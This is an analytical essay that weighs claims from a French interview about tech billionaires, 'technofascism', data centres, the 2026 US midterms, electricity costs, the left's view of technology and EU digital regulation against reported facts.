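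Tesquet largely accepted this. He said that national conservatives such as Steve Bannon distrust the technology elite because people who have changed sides once may do so again. They see Jeff Bezos's and Mark Zuckerberg's public loyalty as token. But he said they regard Thiel as an ideological leader who can keep the movement going whatever the election results. They also see David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, as committed for the long term.

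The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from the Republicans to reach at least 54, and that the Associated Press estimated their House seats at about 255. The technology companies had supported Republican campaign groups with more than 600 million dollars, according to *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting.

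Some of the adapting began before the vote. *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) reports that Meta announced in late October that it was parting with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had managed Zuckerberg's relations with Trump. After the vote, the prediction market Kalshi dropped Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser, citing his firm's investment in a rival, though that investment dated from August. According to 김, OpenAI has hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, and Meta and Palantir have been recruiting lobbyists close to the Democrats.

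This is much as Missika predicted, and the reasons are practical. Democrats plan to call technology executives to testify under oath and to investigate Musk's business with the federal government. Most of the companies' steps, such as hiring a lobbyist, also commit them to very little. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026) reports employees' complaints that their bosses have said almost nothing since the election. Only five weeks before the vote, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman were at the White House to endorse Trump's AI agenda.

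Musk is the main exception. *Elon Musk's terrible, horrible, no good, very bad day* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that he spent 474 million dollars on the Republican side. A few days before the vote he said that Democratic control would bring "the end of democracy in America", and afterwards he reposted comments blaming the result on white people becoming a minority. He did delete a post urging people to vote Republican. But if he cared only about his federal contracts, he would have kept quiet about race. His behaviour therefore supports Tesquet's emphasis on belief more than Hadjadji's view of ideology as a veil for business interests, which Palantir's new lobbyists illustrate better.

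So Missika was right about most of the companies but wrong to say "all". Thiel and Andreessen, whom he set apart, remain the harder test, and a few weeks are too short to settle it. The nationalists have their own reasons to end the alliance. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser wants to send the technology moguls back to Silicon Valley, and Kremer complained that the party had gambled its majority on AI companies' money and ignored its own voters.

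### Defence contracts and crypto money

In support of her materialist reading, Hadjadji said that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are after a share of the defence budget and that defence is now "their leading growth factor". They do want defence money, but it isn't their main source of growth. Meta's revenue rose by about 30 billion dollars in 2024, the last full year available when she spoke, and about 29 billion of that came from advertising. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is capped at 9 billion dollars over several years and shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, while Amazon's cloud division alone had sales of about 108 billion in 2024. Defence work may matter to these companies politically, but her claim about growth fits Palantir much better.

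She also said that technology money was decisive in Trump's re-election, particularly money from crypto, which she called the leading source of private funding. Crypto firms were the largest corporate donors of the 2024 campaign. But their main political fund, Fairshake, spent its roughly 130 million dollars on congressional races, supported candidates of both parties and stayed out of the presidential contest. Musk, who made his fortune in cars and rockets, gave well over 250 million dollars to Trump's side.

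It is hard to call even Musk's money decisive. Kamala Harris's campaign raised more than Trump's, yet Trump carried all seven swing states, as Mesa recalls. Hadjadji said that "In the United States, money buys power," but the 2026 results also fit poorly with that view. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* describes hundreds of millions of dollars in technology money that went to both parties and largely failed. Crypto money probably had more influence in Congress, where a few well-funded races can frighten many legislators, than on the choice of a president.

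### The French brake

French law supports Hadjadji's view that donation limits would slow the same strategy in France. France has banned companies from funding parties and candidates since 1995. An individual may give up to 4,600 euros to candidates in an election and up to 7,500 euros a year to parties. France also caps campaign spending, at about 22.5 million euros for each finalist in the 2022 presidential election. By comparison, Thiel gave about 15 million dollars to help Vance win a Senate seat.

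Tesquet said this is why Pierre-Édouard Stérin, who likes to see himself as a French Thiel, works at the edge of electoral politics. His Périclès project pays for training, networks and cultural influence, which slows the conquest of power but doesn't prevent it. Verdier listed two further safeguards, the rules on political advertising and on personal data, and warned that all three could fail. He described Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign headquarters, where teams at 54 tables wrote daily messages for narrow groups of voters, using a database with more than 200 facts about each American voter. Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars and won only American Samoa, so his campaign is weak evidence that the method works.

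Hadjadji also noted many attempts to move French opinion to the right. Missika compared the news channel CNews with Fox News and said that French broadcasting now looks much like American broadcasting did about fifteen years ago. Campaign finance law does little about such attempts, since a billionaire who owns a channel can support a political movement all year without donating to any candidate.

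## What she wants done, and the doubts her interviewers raised

Near the end of Hadjadji and Tesquet's interview with La Grande Conversation, Verdier said his one regret about the book was that its call to action takes up only the last two pages. He liked those pages, which discuss local solidarity and empathy and mention the philosopher Cynthia Fleury. But he wondered whether solidarity and empathy were enough to meet a geopolitical challenge that also involves power relations, and asked whether they had thought of other responses since.

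Hadjadji conceded that *Apocalypse Nerds* could have made it clearer that ideology hides interests. She therefore wants opponents to look past the ideology to what these men will leave behind: ever larger data centres, limitless extraction, and infrastructure that is increasingly integrated and privately owned. She wants people to resist these developments.

This answers part of Verdier's doubt. A data centre needs land, permits, water and a connection to the grid, and local officials or regulators can often refuse them. Data Center Watch, an American research project, reported in 2025 that local opposition had helped to block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion. It also found that slightly more Republican than Democratic officials had publicly opposed the projects. Hadjadji addresses only the left, but she could find allies well beyond it on this subject.

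A company can take a rejected project elsewhere, which is the harder problem. In the introduction published by La Fabrique, Régnauld compares data centres with the giant irrigation reservoirs that the French environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre has fought. Protesters can occupy a reservoir, but digital infrastructure is scattered and harder to oppose politically. He cites a campaign group that counted about fifteen local fights over data centres in France by December 2025. He welcomes these fights but thinks they will not be enough unless someone also challenges the decisions that make the buildings seem necessary.

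Prévost (2026) is more hopeful in *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme*. He argues that opposition to AI and data centres became mainstream in both the West and the global South in 2026, and that the French left should take it up before the presidential election.

### Who pays for the electricity

Hadjadji's most concrete complaint about data centres is that when one opens in the United States, electricity prices rise and private individuals bear the cost. This fairly describes some regions, but not the whole country.

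The best evidence for it comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a later year, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. When expected demand gets close to the available supply, the price rises for everyone, so a household can pay more without using any more power. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in January 2026 that existing and expected data centres had added about 23 billion dollars to the cost of the last three auctions, nearly half the total.

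However, a 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in American states where demand grew more. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so additional sales can spread it over more customers. But the data end before much of the AI build-out, and the pattern may not hold where new demand requires expensive new lines and power stations.

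The effect on bills therefore depends on a region's spare capacity and the rates regulators set for large customers. In January 2026, a few days before the interview came out, Microsoft promised to ask for rates high enough to cover the cost of powering its data centres. If companies kept such promises, Hadjadji's argument about bills would no longer hold, but her objections to extraction and private control would. Higher bills are a better reason to change electricity rates than to oppose the build-out as a whole.

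Total demand for power is harder to deal with by changing rates. Régnauld cites the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, which expects data centres' share of European electricity consumption to rise from about 2.5 percent to nearly 7.5 percent by 2035.

### Verdier and the owners of AI

Verdier said he avoids a political analysis of AI itself and prefers to concentrate on its owners, because "it is not the technology that is the problem". Hadjadji objected that a handful of companies make most AI. Verdier answered that this was his point, and that people could have developed open-source models, public research and public infrastructure instead.

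Hadjadji replied that nobody was going to stop the researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, or attempts to build local AI. But she wants much more explicit opposition to what she called an organised system of predation. By this she means politically supported gigantic investments and capture of resources to feed an economy closed in on itself.

Hadjadji and Verdier agree that a few companies have too much control and that public research should continue. They would probably disagree about a very large publicly owned data centre, which would use as much land, water and electricity as a private one. Verdier's argument gives no reason to object to it. Hadjadji could object to it on the grounds of extraction, though not of corporate capture, and she did not say which of the two matters more to her.

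Verdier's alternative has been tried on a modest scale. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, an open language model trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It was large for its time, but four months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which became far more popular. Open models can also leave ownership of the infrastructure unchanged. Meta and Alibaba have released such models and still own their data centres.

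The journalist Romaric Godin makes a stronger argument for Hadjadji's side than she did. Guillaud (2026), in *La gauche doit-elle céder au chant de l’IA générative ?*, quotes his view that a state taking control of AI today would supply it to the capitalist economy as a raw material. It would try to make AI abundant and have little interest in restraint. Power would shift among capitalists, but the technology's purpose would stay the same.

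French policy partly supports Godin's point. In February 2025 Macron announced 109 billion euros for data centres in France, mostly private money. But Godin assumes the government would keep today's priorities. Voters who elected a government to nationalise AI might also want it to limit how much AI the country uses.

Hadjadji's objections would apply even to AI that worked exactly as its makers intended. No one in the interview mentioned accidents or the loss of human control over AI systems, so it doesn't show what she thinks about either.

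### Technology and the left's idea of the future

Hadjadji also wants the left to give up the idea that technology can bring emancipation, which she calls a historical illusion, and which some Marxists kept alive. She said the idea is completely obsolete under present conditions. She thinks the left has too little doctrine on the subject and is too content with a neoliberal status quo.

A week earlier, in *La gauche face à l'IA*, an article for the French magazine Socialter, she described a left that has swung between faith in machines and hostility to them. Her example of faith is Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who imagined that a fully automated economy would abolish social classes. She finds more ambivalence in Marx, who thought machines let the capitalist save on labour but could also free the worker's time, provided workers escaped the capitalist organisation of production.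 On that reading, Marx did not share the illusion she criticises, because he thought machines would free nobody without political change.

The hostile tradition descends from Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, and some of its heirs reject the whole technical system and call for people to unplug. Hadjadji quotes Régnauld's objection to them, that treating "technology" as a single block makes it impossible to think about uses that people choose together, or about how to scale down the techniques they depend on. She therefore knew the case against total rejection when she called for more frontal opposition in the interview.

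The article also discusses jobs, which hardly came up in the interview. Hadjadji notes that American employers cut more than 150,000 jobs in October 2025 and says that companies everywhere justify such cuts by the need to save money, with AI as support. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm that counted the cuts, reported that employers attributed about 31,000 of them to AI. That is a lot for one month, but employers gave other reasons for most of the cuts.

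Verdier thought the left's problem was that it had no project. He said the left had not talked about technology for twenty years, "since Hourtin perhaps". He was referring to a 1997 speech in which the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin set out plans for France to catch up on the internet, so the silence would be closer to thirty years.

Missika went further and said the left had used up its programme. He said its utopia in the nineteenth century was the welfare state, and now that the welfare state exists, 90 percent of what the left says is about defending it. This is an oversimplification. Many nineteenth-century socialists wanted to end private ownership of industry, which never happened, and the French left spent much of 2025 campaigning for a new minimum tax on very large fortunes. But Missika is right that neither goal gives people much of a picture of life with new technology.

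Hadjadji largely accepted the criticism. She said the left has to take back utopia-making from the technofascists, whose Promethean visions "bewitch us collectively". Tesquet agreed that the technofascists have a near monopoly on the future, and gave the example of Tesla's shareholders, who approved a pay package for Musk that could in theory reach a trillion dollars.

Verdier then asked, laughing, whether the answer was left accelerationism, the view that the left should take over capitalist technology and use it to move beyond capitalism. Hadjadji said she had been very sceptical when she read its authors, but found it interesting that they had noticed the left used to be able to shape utopias and has lost that ability to others. The dominant utopias today belong to technological capitalism, and she thinks they fit well with fascism.

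Hadjadji agrees with the accelerationists about what went wrong, but can hardly adopt their remedy. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wrote the movement's manifesto, want the left to use every advance that capitalism has made possible. That looks very much like the faith in technology she wants the left to drop. Régnauld criticises the accelerationists more harshly, citing critics who argue that capitalists design technology for profit and for control over work, so a new owner would have to transform it as well as take it over. He adds that the programme never had enough popular support, and that the far right has since captured the idea of acceleration.

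Even so, Régnauld thinks there is a good question in the manifesto about whether small, temporary spaces outside capitalism could ever be enough. Verdier had much the same doubt about local solidarity. Hadjadji answered that the left should define post-capitalism and a concrete path towards it. She said a few people were starting on this, but named none of them and described no first step.

### What European law can do

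Europe already has two laws that apply to these companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. The speaker, who is probably Hadjadji although the printed layout leaves some doubt, said that the AI Act had been made almost harmless and was not in use, but that the DSA had at least allowed some action, notably against X. She thought this might partly explain Washington's hostility to Europe, since Europe had shown that it was willing to penalize the platforms financially.

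She was right about X. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the company 120 million euros, its first fine under the DSA. The Commission objected to blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The next day Musk called for the abolition of the European Union. In late January 2026, a week after the interview came out, the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. But the fine is small for the richest man in the world, and it did not address the older, more political complaint that X spreads illegal content and disinformation.

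Her verdict on the AI Act was somewhat early, because much of the law did not yet apply. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Commission could not fine those makers until August 2026. The strictest rules, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, were due to start that same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 at the earliest. The delay supports her suspicion that European governments are weakening the law, though the Commission can now fine AI companies, which it could not do when she spoke.

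Oddly, she left the EU's Digital Services Act out of her answer to Verdier. It lets a public body fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, which comes closer to matching the companies' strength than anything in the book's last two pages.

### Régnauld's more practical programme

Verdier told Hadjadji that her strategy was "already a good start". She wants to resist the expansion of data centres, extraction and privatised infrastructure, but did not say whether that means banning new sites, taxing them, limiting their size or taking them into public ownership. The only actor she named was "the left", which could mean a party in government, a trade union or a small group at a planning meeting. Trench Tech advertised its episode with the authors as covering public and civic responses that could slow technofascism, but the episode summary lists none.

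Régnauld starts from a similar criticism of the industry but goes further in his proposals. His central proposal is democratic control over the design of technology. Society would cut back technology where necessary and decide openly what the rest is for. He wants unions to take this up at work, and public services and local authorities to organise the discussion about needs and uses. He also proposes a right not to digitise certain activities, or to reverse their digitisation, and the socialisation of infrastructure under democratic control. He criticises people who see a halt or moratorium on AI as the only solution and do not challenge capitalism, but this criticism would not apply to Hadjadji.

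The right not to digitise is the most practical of these ideas, and French courts have already moved towards it. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled that the government must offer an alternative to foreigners who cannot apply for a residence permit online. A union or a charity could bring similar cases about other services without waiting for a change of government.

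Socialised infrastructure is much further off. Régnauld himself notes that data centres in France mostly host American AI systems, and that the French are among the world's heaviest users of generative AI. A French government could take over the buildings, but the American companies would still own the models and could withdraw them.
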